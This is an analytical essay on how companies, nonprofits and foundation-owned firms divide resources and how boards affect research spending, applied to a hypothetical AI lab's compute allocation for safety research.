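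Companies also have slack, meaning resources that the official process has not committed. In Burgelman's account, middle managers use slack for projects outside the official strategy, and top managers tolerate this until a project gets too big to hide. Safety researchers at a lab might likewise run small experiments on idle computers. Idle capacity would be a poor substitute for an earmark, because it would disappear whenever customers needed it.

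Leaders can regain control. Burgelman describes Intel's second period, after it had left memory, as a rare case of a leader setting a strategy and getting the company to pursue it relentlessly. Delegated allocation can also work well. *Resource Allocation Capability and Routines in Multi-Business Firms* (Maritan and Helfat, 2023) disputes the impression from earlier research that firms often misallocate resources, and finds that firms can and do use routines to allocate them effectively. A routine can serve a mission as well as it serves profit if someone can turn the mission into instructions as definite as margin per wafer.

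### What chief executives delegate

Case studies cannot show how common such delegation is, so Graham, Harvey and Puri surveyed executives for *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (2015). In February 2006, 1,180 American chief executives and 549 American finance chiefs responded, as did several hundred executives in Europe and Asia. Most of the analysis covers the American chief executives, 88% of whom ran private companies. The median company had annual sales of $62 million and two lines of business, so it was much smaller than Intel.

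The survey covered five kinds of decision: acquisitions, borrowing, payments to shareholders, investment and the division of capital among a company's activities. Chief executives rated each from 1 (they decided alone) to 7 (they left it entirely to other managers). They delegated acquisitions least, with 46.5% answering 1 or 2. They delegated investment and the division of capital most, which Graham and colleagues attribute to the amount of information these decisions require from subordinates.

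Business Roundtable also wants boards to have a real say over acquisitions. Directors and chief executives thus tend to concentrate on the same large, rare decisions and leave more of the regular division of resources to others. However, the survey compared input only "amongst the management team", so it could not measure the board's influence, and a chief executive who answered 1 might still have had a demanding board.

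Chief executives delegated more in large companies and in those with several lines of business. They were also more likely to let others decide how to divide capital if the company had recently made two or more acquisitions. These patterns fit Aghion and Tirole's argument that overloaded superiors give up real authority. Chief executives delegated less if they had been in the job for more than eight years, had a background in finance, or received more of their pay in bonuses, shares and options. Graham and colleagues add that chief executives' own knowledge made less difference to the decisions they delegated most. A founder who knows an AI lab's technology thoroughly may therefore still let others divide much of its compute as the lab grows.

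Graham and colleagues also asked executives to rate, from 1 to 5, ten criteria for dividing capital among divisions. One was net present value, which is what a project's future income is worth today minus its cost. A project that costs $10 million now and brings in $13.31 million in two years has a net present value of $1 million if the company discounts future income at 10% a year. A $10 million safety experiment that brings in nothing has a net present value of minus $10 million, unless somebody assigns a dollar value to the harm it might prevent.

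Graham and colleagues found that most companies used net present value, but also the divisional manager's reputation, the timing of a project's income and senior managers' "gut feel". The question about reputation referred to a manager's record of delivering on earlier projects, much like the record Bower's division heads were trying to protect. Relying on this record makes sense because division managers know more than headquarters and may exaggerate what their projects will earn. A manager with a reputation to lose has more to fear from a disappointing result. But using reputation this way puts safety researchers at a disadvantage if their best work prevents accidents, because it is hard to get credit for prevention.

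Top managers have more influence when they divide money by gut feel than they would under a purely financial rule. Their decisions are also harder for a board to check, because directors have no calculation to repeat. Corporate politics and a preference for giving divisions equal amounts mattered more in Europe and Asia than in the United States.

### How headquarters tries to keep control

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey published in *Management Science*, looks more closely at the conflicts between headquarters and divisions. In spring 2010, the finance chiefs of 115 Western European companies said whether they agreed with several statements about their division managers. Each company had at least two lines of business and an internal capital market, in which headquarters collects money from the divisions and they compete for a share of it. More than four-fifths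 of the companies were publicly traded.

| Statement about division managers | Agreed |
|---|---|
| They know more about their businesses than headquarters does | 71% |
| They would care more about attracting investors if they ran independent companies | 62% |
| They try to influence how headquarters allocates capital | 56% |
| They prefer running large divisions to small ones | 56% |
| They would be more entrepreneurial if they ran independent companies | 43% |
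| They would work harder if they ran independent companies | 11% |

Finance chiefs worried more about division managers who wanted bigger divisions and lobbied for them than about lazy ones, and hardly any thought their division managers were lazy. Among finance chiefs who saw a strong desire for bigger divisions, 68% also saw attempts to influence headquarters, compared with 40% of the others. Hard work can make this agency problem worse, since an energetic manager may lobby more effectively.

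Nearly every company kept major investments under central control and required divisions to get approval for spending above a set limit. The median limit was €100,000 at companies with sales of up to €1 billion, and €2 million at larger ones. Headquarters received a median of 20 investment proposals a year. On average, about 40% of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. The other 60% needed approval from top managers but not necessarily from the board, so directors probably voted on a smaller share.

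Finance chiefs used several methods to correct for biased proposals. One was to demand a higher return than the company needed. If the company needs a 10% return but managers tend to add five percentage points to their forecasts, headquarters can require 15%. But this punishes honesty, because a manager who truthfully forecasts 13% is refused, while another who expects 9% and claims 16% gets the money. Companies also tied division managers' pay to the results of the whole company and relied on figures that were easy to verify.

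When companies thought agency problems were severe, they tended to use a harsher method, which limited a division's investment to the cash it generated itself. A lab that adopted this method without an exception for its safety team would close the team, because it generates no cash. Headquarters also used its own information, such as its strategic plans and its opinion of each manager's ability. Finance chiefs stressed that a shortage of staff, like a shortage of money, could hold up a project. An earmark of compute therefore does little for a safety team with too few researchers to use it.

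Many finance chiefs said that their companies spread capital more evenly across divisions than financial criteria would suggest. Their most important reason was that people inside and outside the company treat the allocation as a signal. If headquarters cuts a division's money sharply, the division's employees may conclude that it has no future. The same concern could protect safety research at a lab whose employees and investors watch how much compute that research gets. But it would protect the share that people can see, which might be the share planned in December rather than the share in use by the following autumn.

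Companies may also leave allocation to divisions because reallocating centrally is slow. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Put your resources to work strategies for business success* describes research on 340 diversified American companies from 2001 to 2017. It suggests that a headquarters overseeing many dissimilar businesses may lack the knowledge to move capital between them and may therefore leave the existing split unchanged. Directors, who know less about each activity than headquarters does, could have the same difficulty if they tried to revise a lab's allocation every month.

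### How far the evidence applies to an AI lab

Both surveys record what executives said, which may differ from what they did. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but it also prevented researchers from checking them against company accounts. About one in nine of the chief executives and European finance chiefs invited took part. More than half of the European companies that took part were from German-speaking countries, compared with 31% of those invited. Each survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot establish, for instance, that growth causes a chief executive to delegate.

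The answers also came from chief executives and finance chiefs. Chief executives may overstate their own part in decisions, and finance chiefs were describing the motives of division managers, who compete for money that headquarters controls. Division managers might have complained that headquarters did not understand their work. The estimate that 40% of spending needs no central approval is more reliable than the opinions about motives, because a finance chief should know the company's approval rules. It also fits Bower's and Burgelman's work, which did not depend on a questionnaire.

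Most divisions of ordinary companies sell something, so headquarters can compare their returns, however imperfectly. Safety research and early work on a new model have no sales to compare, which could strengthen either the chief executive or the researchers whose opinion the chief executive trusts.

A lab's compute is more like Intel's factory capacity than a division's budget, because different teams can use the same equipment for different purposes. A lab can therefore easily reassign compute without the kind of large purchase that would alert its board. But if every team draws on one pool, a chief executive can also monitor it more easily than the accounts of a dozen separate businesses, and may choose to keep control of it. The surveys covered capital, not computing capacity, so they cannot show which tendency is stronger.

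## Whether different boards lead to different spending

Executives and their subordinates may divide most of the money, but a board could still change how it is divided by choosing different executives or making them more cautious. Economists have looked for both effects by comparing hundreds or thousands of companies. They usually measure long-term investment by spending on research and development (R&D), and many also count patents.

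### Different executives, different budgets

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked slightly more than 500 top executives who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999. The sample covered about 600 companies, and each executive had spent at least three years at two or more of them. Following one person between companies helps separate the executive's effect on spending from the employer's. If research spending rises above each company's usual level while that person is there, the executive may be the reason.

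Bertrand and Schoar first built a statistical model that predicted each company's spending from its long-run average, the year and a few financial figures, such as size and profitability. They then added a separate effect for each executive. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each decision that the model explained, adjusted for the number of variables.

| Decision | No executives in the model | Chief executives added | All top executives added |
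|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| R&D | 78% | 79% | 83% |

The basic model left 22 percentage points of the variation in R&D unexplained, and executives accounted for five of them. One of those five came from chief executives, and the other four came from finance chiefs and other senior managers, many of them division heads, whom the board usually does not choose itself. For dividends, executives accounted for seven points, six of which came from chief executives. On these figures, a board that picks a chief executive has more influence over dividends than over R&D. The categories are rough, however, because Bertrand and Schoar grouped executives by the last job in which they observed them, so some of the "chief executives" had held a lower position at their first company.

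Executives also seemed to bring their spending habits from one company to the next. If an executive's first company had spent one percentage point more on R&D than the model predicted, the second typically spent 0.65 points more. For capital investment, the figure was only 0.05. To check whether the second company's spending had changed before the executive arrived, Bertrand and Schoar repeated the comparison using the three years before the arrival, and the R&D figure fell to 0.09. They also found that executives who made more acquisitions tended to spend less on R&D. A board that hires an executive who favors acquisitions may therefore end up with less R&D without having voted to reduce it.

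Companies do not hire executives at random, so Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured executives' causal effect. A board might decide to expand research, choose a chief executive who had done so elsewhere, and wait for that person to arrive before increasing spending. Spending would then change when the executive arrived, as it did in the data, even though the board had made the decision.

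A more serious doubt concerns the method. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to repeat the study and generally got weaker results. They then assigned executives at random to companies where they had never worked, and the results were about as strong as those based on the executives' real careers. A likely reason is that a company's spending changes slowly, so a model that fits a separate effect to almost any run of years will seem to explain some of that spending. Jarosiewicz and Ross conclude that much of the apparent influence of executives may be a statistical artefact, though they add that financial statements may be too crude to show how managers differ.

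The method also cannot measure the influence of a founder who never works anywhere else, because the model attributes that person's habits to the company. The single percentage point for R&D is therefore weak evidence that the choice of chief executive hardly matters at an AI lab.

### Dismissal after poor results

Boards can also influence sitting executives by threatening to dismiss them. Chief executives are more likely to leave after poor results, but some may resign from a sense of failure or under pressure from shareholders. To identify the board's role in these departures, *Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) compared boards dominated by insiders with those dominated by outsiders.

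Weisbach found that chief executives' departures depended more on company results when outsiders dominated the board than when insiders did, according to the survey he later wrote with Adams and Hermalin. In a hypothetical example, 4% of chief executives leave after a good year under either kind of board, but after a bad year 6% leave if insiders dominate and 10% if outsiders do. The four extra points would suggest that outside directors react more strongly to poor results. Adams and colleagues also cite Goyal and Park, who found that departures depended less on results when the chief executive chaired the board. Perry found that they depended more on results when the company gave its outside directors incentive pay.

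Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, found that American rules requiring more independent directors did not reduce excessive pay or raise low turnover among chief executives. The companies that had to change their boards did not outperform the market either. Kay and Vojtech think the best explanation is that companies had already chosen arrangements that suited them. So even if independent boards are more willing to dismiss a chief executive, their independence may not be the cause.

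The effect of a dismissal threat on spending depends on what the directors count as failure. The studies of dismissal measure performance by profits or share prices. A chief executive who expects to lose the job after two poor years has a reason to cut research that won't produce results until the fifth. If the directors of the hypothetical AI lab learned that safety research had fallen from 15 units of compute to 9 and treated this as a poor result, the same threat would protect long-term work.

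### Why boards are hard to compare

Companies choose their boards to suit their circumstances, and those circumstances also affect their spending. Suppose a drug company has four insiders on its board, because its scientists understand the business best, and spends 10% of its revenue on R&D. A supermarket chain has one insider and spends 1%. Across these two companies, each extra insider goes with three more percentage points of revenue spent on R&D. But promoting three store managers to the supermarket's board would not raise its R&D spending to 10%.

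Economists call this problem endogeneity, and Adams and colleagues regard it as the main difficulty in research on boards. A company whose board seems poor may still have the best one available to it, so copying the board of a more successful company could make it worse off. As an example, they cite Yermack, who found that companies with smaller boards were worth more relative to their assets. Coles and co-authors later allowed for differences between companies and found the opposite for those with many lines of business or a lot of debt.

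The make-up of a board also changes slowly. Kim, Graham and Leary, in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, report that about a third of directors leave when a new chief executive arrives, but their replacements are much the same mix of independent and other directors. On average, companies that start with a mostly independent board still have one 30 years later. A lasting trait of the company could therefore explain both the board and the research budget.

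Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of similar size, industry and profitability, but they can only adjust for differences they can measure. A better method is to follow each company over time, which removes the effect of its permanent traits. Board and spending changes may still have a common cause, such as a crisis that leads a company to appoint new outside directors and cut research in the same year.

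A law that forces some companies to change their boards offers a stronger test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock exchange rules that followed it required many American companies to appoint more independent directors. Suppose R&D at those companies rose from 4% of sales to 4.6%, while at companies that already met the rules it rose from 5% to 5.4%. The second group shows what might have happened without the new directors, so researchers would attribute only the extra 0.2 percentage points to them.

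This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same path. That assumption is questionable here because companies with few independent directors already differed from the rest, and the same reforms brought stricter financial controls, which could have affected research on their own. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes clean evidence on mandatory independence as "limited and contested".

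### Insiders, monitoring and research budgets

In 1991, Barry Baysinger, Rita Kosnik and Thomas Turk found that large US companies with a larger share of inside directors spent more on R&D, according to Ahmad and Kowalewski's *Board Reforms and Innovation* (2021). Companies with institutional investors, such as pension funds, also spent more. Inside directors may be better able to distinguish promising experiments that failed from foolish ones, which would make managers less afraid to experiment. But insiders might simply like larger budgets, or companies that depend on research might put their research chiefs on the board. The study cannot rule out either possibility because it compared companies that chose their own boards.

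In 2006, Yasemin Kor found no evidence that companies with a larger share of outsiders on their boards spent more on research, but she did find higher spending at companies that separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. This suggests that the share of outsiders is a poor measure of how a board behaves, and some later researchers have instead studied how directors spend their time.

*The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three committees that do most of a board's monitoring, which handle audits, executive pay and nominations. According to a 2010 summary of the study, the sample covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US firms, from 1998 to 2006.

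Boards that monitored intensely were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, paid less excess compensation and oversaw more reliable accounts. But their companies spent less on R&D, received lower-quality patents and made worse acquisitions. The companies were also worth less relative to their assets, especially if the business was complex or depended on innovation. Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who does not see the board as supportive will prefer routine projects with fairly safe outcomes.

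Their measure may also reflect how few independent directors a board has. Suppose each of the three committees has three seats, making nine in all. If a board has four independent directors, at least three of them must sit on two or more committees, so the board counts as intensely monitoring however relaxed its members are. A board with nine independent directors can give each of them one seat. The companies with weaker innovation may therefore have had too few independent directors to share the work, leaving them little time to advise anyone. That would still support the view that monitoring and advising compete for directors' time, but it would not prove that scrutiny discourages executives from pursuing research.

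Ahmad and Kowalewski reached a result more favourable to reform. They studied listed non-financial companies in about 40 countries that introduced board reforms between 1998 and 2008. Most reforms required more independent directors, independent audit committees or a separation of the chief executive and the chair. The sample contained 78,272 yearly observations of companies, from five years before each reform to five years after. R&D rose relative to sales when compared with companies in countries without a reform at that time, and it rose most in high technology and health. The increase appeared only after the reforms, and it disappeared when Ahmad and Kowalewski gave countries random reform dates.

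They recorded a company's R&D as zero if the database had no figure for it, which could have exaggerated the increase. A company that had always spent 3% of its sales on research, but began to report it only after a reform, would appear to have raised its spending from zero to 3%. Reforms that strengthen audit committees could well make companies disclose more. The random dates do not rule this out, since better reporting would also start at the time of the real reform.

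Other studies of such reforms have conflicting results. Ahmad and Kowalewski cite Bargeron and co-authors, who found that American companies cut R&D significantly after Sarbanes-Oxley compared with companies abroad. Driver and Guedes found that stronger overall governance was associated with less R&D at British companies. But Gu and Zhang found that American companies obtained more patents after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that these patents were cited more. Because the Act changed much more than boards, none of these results can settle whether independent directors raise or lower research spending.

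Part of the disagreement may arise because outsiders can learn about some companies more easily than others. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied companies that the American reforms required to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was hard. This is good support for the theories in which directors' knowledge matters more than their independence, although the result concerns financial performance, not research. An AI lab is probably one of the companies that outsiders find hard to learn about, because its researchers hold much of the relevant knowledge.

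### More patents in familiar fields

Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, used the American regulatory changes to study the kind of research companies did. Companies that moved to independent boards obtained more patents, and those patents received more total citations from later patents. The extra patents were mainly in crowded areas of technology and in areas the companies already knew.

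A company that takes more risks should produce more failures, whose patents nobody cites, and more breakthroughs, whose patents many later inventors cite. Balsmeier and colleagues found no significant change in either group. The increase came mainly from patents with a moderate number of citations, as one would expect if managers worked harder on projects already likely to succeed.

This study is the most informative of the group for a board that wants a particular kind of research, because it distinguishes the kind of inventive work from the amount. However, highly cited patents are rare, so even a large change in their number may be hard to distinguish from chance. The evidence that independent boards led to more incremental work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they left breakthroughs unaffected.

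Friendlier boards do not seem to hold back patenting either. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* concerns directors who joined after the current chief executive took office and may therefore feel some loyalty to them. For a typical company, one more such director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year. Most of this association came from co-opted directors who also counted as independent. This fits Adams and Ferreira's argument that a chief executive shares more information with a board that is not too strict, but the association is small, and successful innovators may be better able to choose their own directors.

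The effect of outside directors may also depend on competition. *Outside Directors on the Board, Competition and Innovation* (2018), a study of 1,393 listed European companies from 2005 to 2010, found that a larger share of outside directors was associated with fewer patent applications, but only in markets with little competition. AI labs compete fiercely, so the study gives little reason to expect outside directors to reduce the labs' inventive work.

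### Research that takes years to pay off

A company's total R&D spending is a poor guide to how long it will wait for results, because the total includes work on next year's product as well as work that may take a decade. In the invented lab's December plan, the 40 units for new models and the 15 for safety research would probably both count as R&D. If the chief executive moved six units from safety research to new models, R&D would stay at 55 units, and a study of R&D totals would show no change.

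The rise in R&D that Ahmad and Kowalewski found is compatible with the move towards familiar fields that Balsmeier and colleagues found, because executives under closer supervision might spend more on research while choosing safer projects. The evidence on total research spending is contradictory, and the most careful studies do not justify a confident prediction in either direction. The evidence that closer supervision makes research more cautious is better, though still limited.

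In theory, a strong board might discourage long-term effort even if its members value the results. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a chief executive can make a personal effort that improves a project's chance of success. Suppose this effort means spending two difficult years building a research programme. A strong board can later threaten to hire somebody else and use that threat to cut the chief executive's pay, which removes the reward for the effort. A chief executive who foresees this may not make the effort. A weaker board would replace only a chief executive who had not made the effort, so making it is worthwhile.

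A mission-controlled lab might avoid this discouragement if its directors checked strictly that safety research received its 15 units but accepted that many experiments would fail. None of these studies tests that arrangement. They classify directors by their ties to management or their committee work, not by how long they are willing to wait for a benefit, and most of the directors served companies whose investors expected a return. Directors chosen for a mission might supervise just as closely but favour longer projects.

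### What patents leave out

Patent counts can miss valuable research done for a public purpose. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Companies apply for patents on inventions they want to own, but research done for a public purpose is often most useful if anyone can use it. Suppose one team at the hypothetical lab obtains 12 patents on cheaper ways to serve customers. Another team discovers that a common safety test fails to detect dangerous behaviour, and publishes the finding so that every lab can stop relying on the test. A patent count would include the first team's 12 inventions but nothing from the second team.

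Counting citations does not solve this problem, because the studies count citations in later patents. These can show that an invention was useful to other inventors seeking patents, but not that it prevented an accident or led a lab to abandon an unsafe product. Research that ends with a decision not to build something may leave no patent to cite.

The number of patents can also rise without any change in research. New directors who worry about protecting the company's assets may encourage its lawyers to patent work that it would previously have kept secret or left unprotected. To find out whether a board had changed research done for a public purpose, an investigator would need records of the compute and staff each project received, and outside specialists to judge what the projects had achieved.

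## Whether nonprofit or foundation control changes the pattern

Most companies in these studies had investors who expected a return. Nonprofits have no such investors, and some large companies have a nonprofit as their controlling owner. Both kinds of organization can help test the prediction that mission control affects appointments and major approvals more than it affects how executives divide the budget.

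Nonprofit boards might behave differently because, as Fama and Jensen point out, they have no share price to guide them and face no threat of takeover. Suppose a charity's hospital treats 5% more patients this year, but patients with rare diseases wait twice as long. The board has to decide whether that is an improvement before it can judge the executives or their budget.

### Two theories of what a nonprofit board is for

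In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist because donors and customers cannot always check what they paid for. Someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad, for example, rarely learns whether the food arrived. If a business did this work, its owners could deliver less food and keep the difference. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but cannot distribute it to the people who control it, so they gain less from cheating. On this account, the ban on distributing profits provides most of the protection, and the board's essential task is to stop insiders from getting around it, such as by paying themselves too much.

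In *Agency Problems and Residual Claims* (1983), a companion to their paper on ownership and control, Fama and Jensen, like Hansmann, thought that having no shareholders protects donations, but they argued that donors also need a board that approves and checks the managers' decisions. The board doesn't write the annual plan in either theory, but a board that followed Fama and Jensen would examine it along with salaries and contracts with insiders, while one that followed Hansmann might examine only the salaries and contracts.

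Donors have some power even if the board does nothing, because they can stop giving. Fama and Jensen describe a stronger version at mutual savings banks and mutual funds, where each depositor or investor can take assets away from the managers by withdrawing money, without organising a campaign. A donor can withhold only future gifts, because the charity keeps what it has already received.

### What American nonprofit boards do

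*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reports the results of the first nationally representative survey of nonprofit boards, which the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, carried out in 2005. The institute sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of a random sample of public charities with at least $25,000 in annual receipts, making sure that the sample included enough large charities. It received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%. Ostrower weighted the answers to represent charities of all sizes.

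| Task | Board "very active" | Board's performance only fair or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a paid chief executive | 54% | 26% |
| Overseeing finances | 52% | 18% |
| Setting policy | 52% | 21% |
| Planning for the future | 44% | 30% |
| Monitoring programmes and services | 32% | 29% |
| Monitoring the board's own performance | 17% | 51% |

Boards were more active in overseeing the chief executive and the finances than in monitoring programmes, which would show them how the organisation had used its money. In 24% of charities, the board was not even somewhat active in monitoring programmes, and 26% of boards did not assess at least every two years whether the organisation was accomplishing its mission. A board can oversee finances very actively, checking that the accounts balance and nobody is stealing, without asking whether money given to one programme should have gone to another.

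Boards of charities with a paid chief executive were more active in financial oversight and in evaluating the executive, but less active in monitoring programmes. Ostrower concludes that once an organisation hires a professional manager, its board shifts towards overseeing that manager. This resembles the division of work in companies, even though charities have no shareholders.

Hansmann distinguished nonprofits whose members or donors elect the board from those whose directors choose their own successors. Ostrower found that boards with at least one director elected by the organisation's members were more active in eight of eleven tasks, including planning, financial oversight and monitoring programmes. Boards that looked for knowledge of the mission when recruiting were more active in seven. Boards that recruited friends of existing directors were less active in every task except fundraising.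 Charities that struggled to find directors had less active boards in all eleven tasks, and 70% of charities reported at least some difficulty.

These are correlations, and an active board may simply attract better candidates. Chief executives also answered the survey themselves and had reason to make their organisations look well governed, so boards may be less active than reported. About two-thirds of the charities spent less than $500,000 a year, and only 2% spent more than $40 million. The survey is therefore good evidence that nonprofit status alone does not make a board attentive to programmes, but weak evidence about how the board of a multibillion-dollar organisation would behave.

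### Gifts that executives may not redirect

Nonprofits do have one kind of earmark that ordinary companies usually lack, the donor-restricted gift. A charity accepts such a gift on condition that it use the money for a stated purpose, and the restriction binds the board as well as the executives. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law that lets the donor release the restriction in writing and lets a court change it if, for instance, the original purpose has become impossible or wasteful. The charity must notify the state attorney general when it asks a court for a change.

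A board-designated fund looks like a donor-restricted fund in a budget, but it constrains the board much less. The directors set aside money that they could have spent on anything, and they can reverse the decision at a later meeting. American accounting rules therefore classify such funds as assets "without donor restrictions".

| Type of money | Who sets the purpose | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
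| Line in an annual budget | Executives, with the board's approval | Often executives |
| Board-designated fund | Board | Board |
| Donor-restricted gift | Donor, when making the gift | Donor or, in limited cases, a court |

If the invented AI lab were a charity and a donor had given it money for five units of compute restricted to safety research, the chief executive could not have moved them to the product when customer demand overwhelmed it in May. If the board, rather than a donor, had designated the units for safety research, the chief executive would have had to ask the directors, who might well have agreed in an emergency.

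Even a gift legally restricted to safety research may not increase the total spent on it. If executives had planned to give safety research 15 units from general funds, they could respond to a gift of five units by providing only 10. Safety research would still have 15 units, and the lab would have five more for other work without breaking the donor's condition. To prevent this, the donor would have to require the lab to maintain its own contribution, and somebody would have to establish how much the lab would have contributed without the gift.

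Enforcement is also weak. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes this to strict rules about who may sue, combined with agency costs that are almost impossible to overcome. It proposes that charities or their founders hire independent agents to monitor compliance and go to court if necessary. Such an agent could help enforce a restriction on compute if given access to the usage records.

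A restriction on a gift binds the nonprofit that accepts it, but it does not automatically bind a company the nonprofit controls. A foundation that wants to reserve part of its company's budget therefore needs some other tool, such as a contract or a provision in the company's charter.

### Companies with a foundation as their owner

The best evidence on foundation-controlled companies comes from Denmark. According to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018), foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically, the founder gives a controlling stake to a foundation late in life and cannot take it back. The foundation's charter gives its directors the job of preserving the company and often allows them to donate surplus money to good causes. Such companies were also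 common in the United States until a 1969 tax law barred private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business's voting shares.

Most of these foundations' directors choose their own successors, although the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Foundation directors receive fixed fees and no share options, and at foundations that control listed companies the fees are about a third of what directors of listed companies earn. Hansmann and Thomsen report that earlier studies found foundation-owned companies roughly as profitable as comparable companies with ordinary investors, although agency theory suggests that directors who neither gain from success nor face removal by shareholders would let managers waste money. The comparison is imperfect, because in several industries the largest Danish companies all belong to foundations.

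A foundation could affect its company by letting it wait longer for results, choosing different directors, or dividing the company's budget itself. Each effect needs separate evidence, because an owner may wait 30 years for a return without ever seeing a research budget.

### A longer horizon

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 for companies in general. Thomsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, industry and profitability, and made separate comparisons with large companies and with family-owned ones.

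Foundation-owned companies relied less on debt. Their owners' capital paid for 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies. After the adjustments, the gap was 11 percentage points against all companies, 8 against large ones and 6 against family firms. A company with less debt is less likely to go bankrupt in a bad year, so it can more easily continue a long project. The largest owner's stake also varied less over time, as expected, since foundations' charters often forbid them to sell.

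The survival figures are more dramatic but less convincing. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that a foundation-owned company has a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. They acknowledge that part of the gap arises because founders usually donate companies that are already established. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year, 60 fail within 20 years, and the founders of five survivors then give their companies to foundations. None of the 60 failures could have counted as foundation-owned, so the five donated companies would look durable even if foundation ownership had no effect on survival.

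Some of the benefit may come from having a committed owner of any kind. Foundation-owned companies were less likely than others to close or disappear in a merger, but Thomsen and colleagues found no clear difference from family firms. The lower debt of foundation-owned companies is better evidence for an effect of foundations themselves, since it also holds in comparison with family firms.

A charitable purpose also does not always make an owner want to keep its company. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which supports a school for children in need, has long held a majority of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company to make the school less dependent on one investment, which was a reasonable way to serve the trust's purpose. Local people feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a court order that temporarily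 blocked the sale. The trustees then abandoned it. Public opposition and the court action did more to keep the company under the trust's control than the trustees' own willingness to hold on to it.

### Control through people

Foundations seem to exert much of their influence through their choice of people. Thomsen and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the number of managers and other differences, foundation-owned companies lost about seven fewer senior managers a year per 100 companies than other companies did. After a loss-making year, the difference slightly reversed. The data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, and the stronger reaction to losses was not statistically clear among large companies. Still, the pattern suggests that foundation boards are more patient with managers in normal times but do not protect them when the company loses money.

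How a foundation is organised may affect how well it judges its company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen first studied this as "managerial distance". An early version of their study covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Their 2013 paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, covered 113 companies, and the 2018 version, which used a "Foundation Governance Index", covered 110.

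The index combines features of a foundation's governance that encourage its directors to see the company as an owner would. For example, foundation directors who also run the company might spend a meeting discussing the problems of a new factory they approved last year, while directors who had no part in approving it would find it easier to ask whether it was worth the cost. The second group is closer to what Hansmann and Thomsen call "virtual owners".

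Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with one another and found that those with a higher score performed better financially. This meant they did not need to find an investor-owned counterpart for every large Danish company. The design also reduces, but does not remove, the problem that companies choose their own governance, because many of the founders who set up these arrangements died long ago.

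Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations. Directors at a distance from the company may be harder for its managers to win over, or they may identify more strongly with their role as the founder's representatives. Hansmann and Thomsen find the second more promising as an explanation for the success of foundation-owned companies, but admit that their data cannot clearly separate the two. In a mission-controlled company, separate boards would be enough to produce the first effect, but the second also depends on directors who feel bound by the founder's purpose.

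This research measures financial performance, and the index partly measures how strongly a foundation's structure directs attention to profit. The results therefore suggest that a well-organised foundation can hold managers to a measurable aim, but they do not show that it could do the same for an aim such as making AI beneficial. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, is similarly favourable to foundation ownership but warns that success depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

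### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and in 2025 it replaced most of the company's board. The foundation owns its stake through an investment company, Novo Holdings. According to Novo Nordisk's *Financial performance*, Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which carry 100 votes each, while the listed B shares carry 10. At the end of 2025, Novo Holdings held 28% of the share capital but about 77% of the votes. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares.

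By early 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly and to sellers of cheap copies of its drugs. The board and the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, agreed that he would leave, and the foundation supported the decision. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016, said the foundation had "expressed an interest in being closer to the discussions in the company's board" (Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*). Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August and on 10 September announced a reorganisation that would cut 9,000 jobs.

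The dispute over Novo Nordisk's board became public on 21 October. The directors had proposed adding members with new skills and keeping others for continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive changes. Helge Lund, the company's chair, said that the two sides could not reach "a common understanding" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Given the foundation's majority of the votes, the directors called a special shareholders' meeting. Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors decided not to stand for election.

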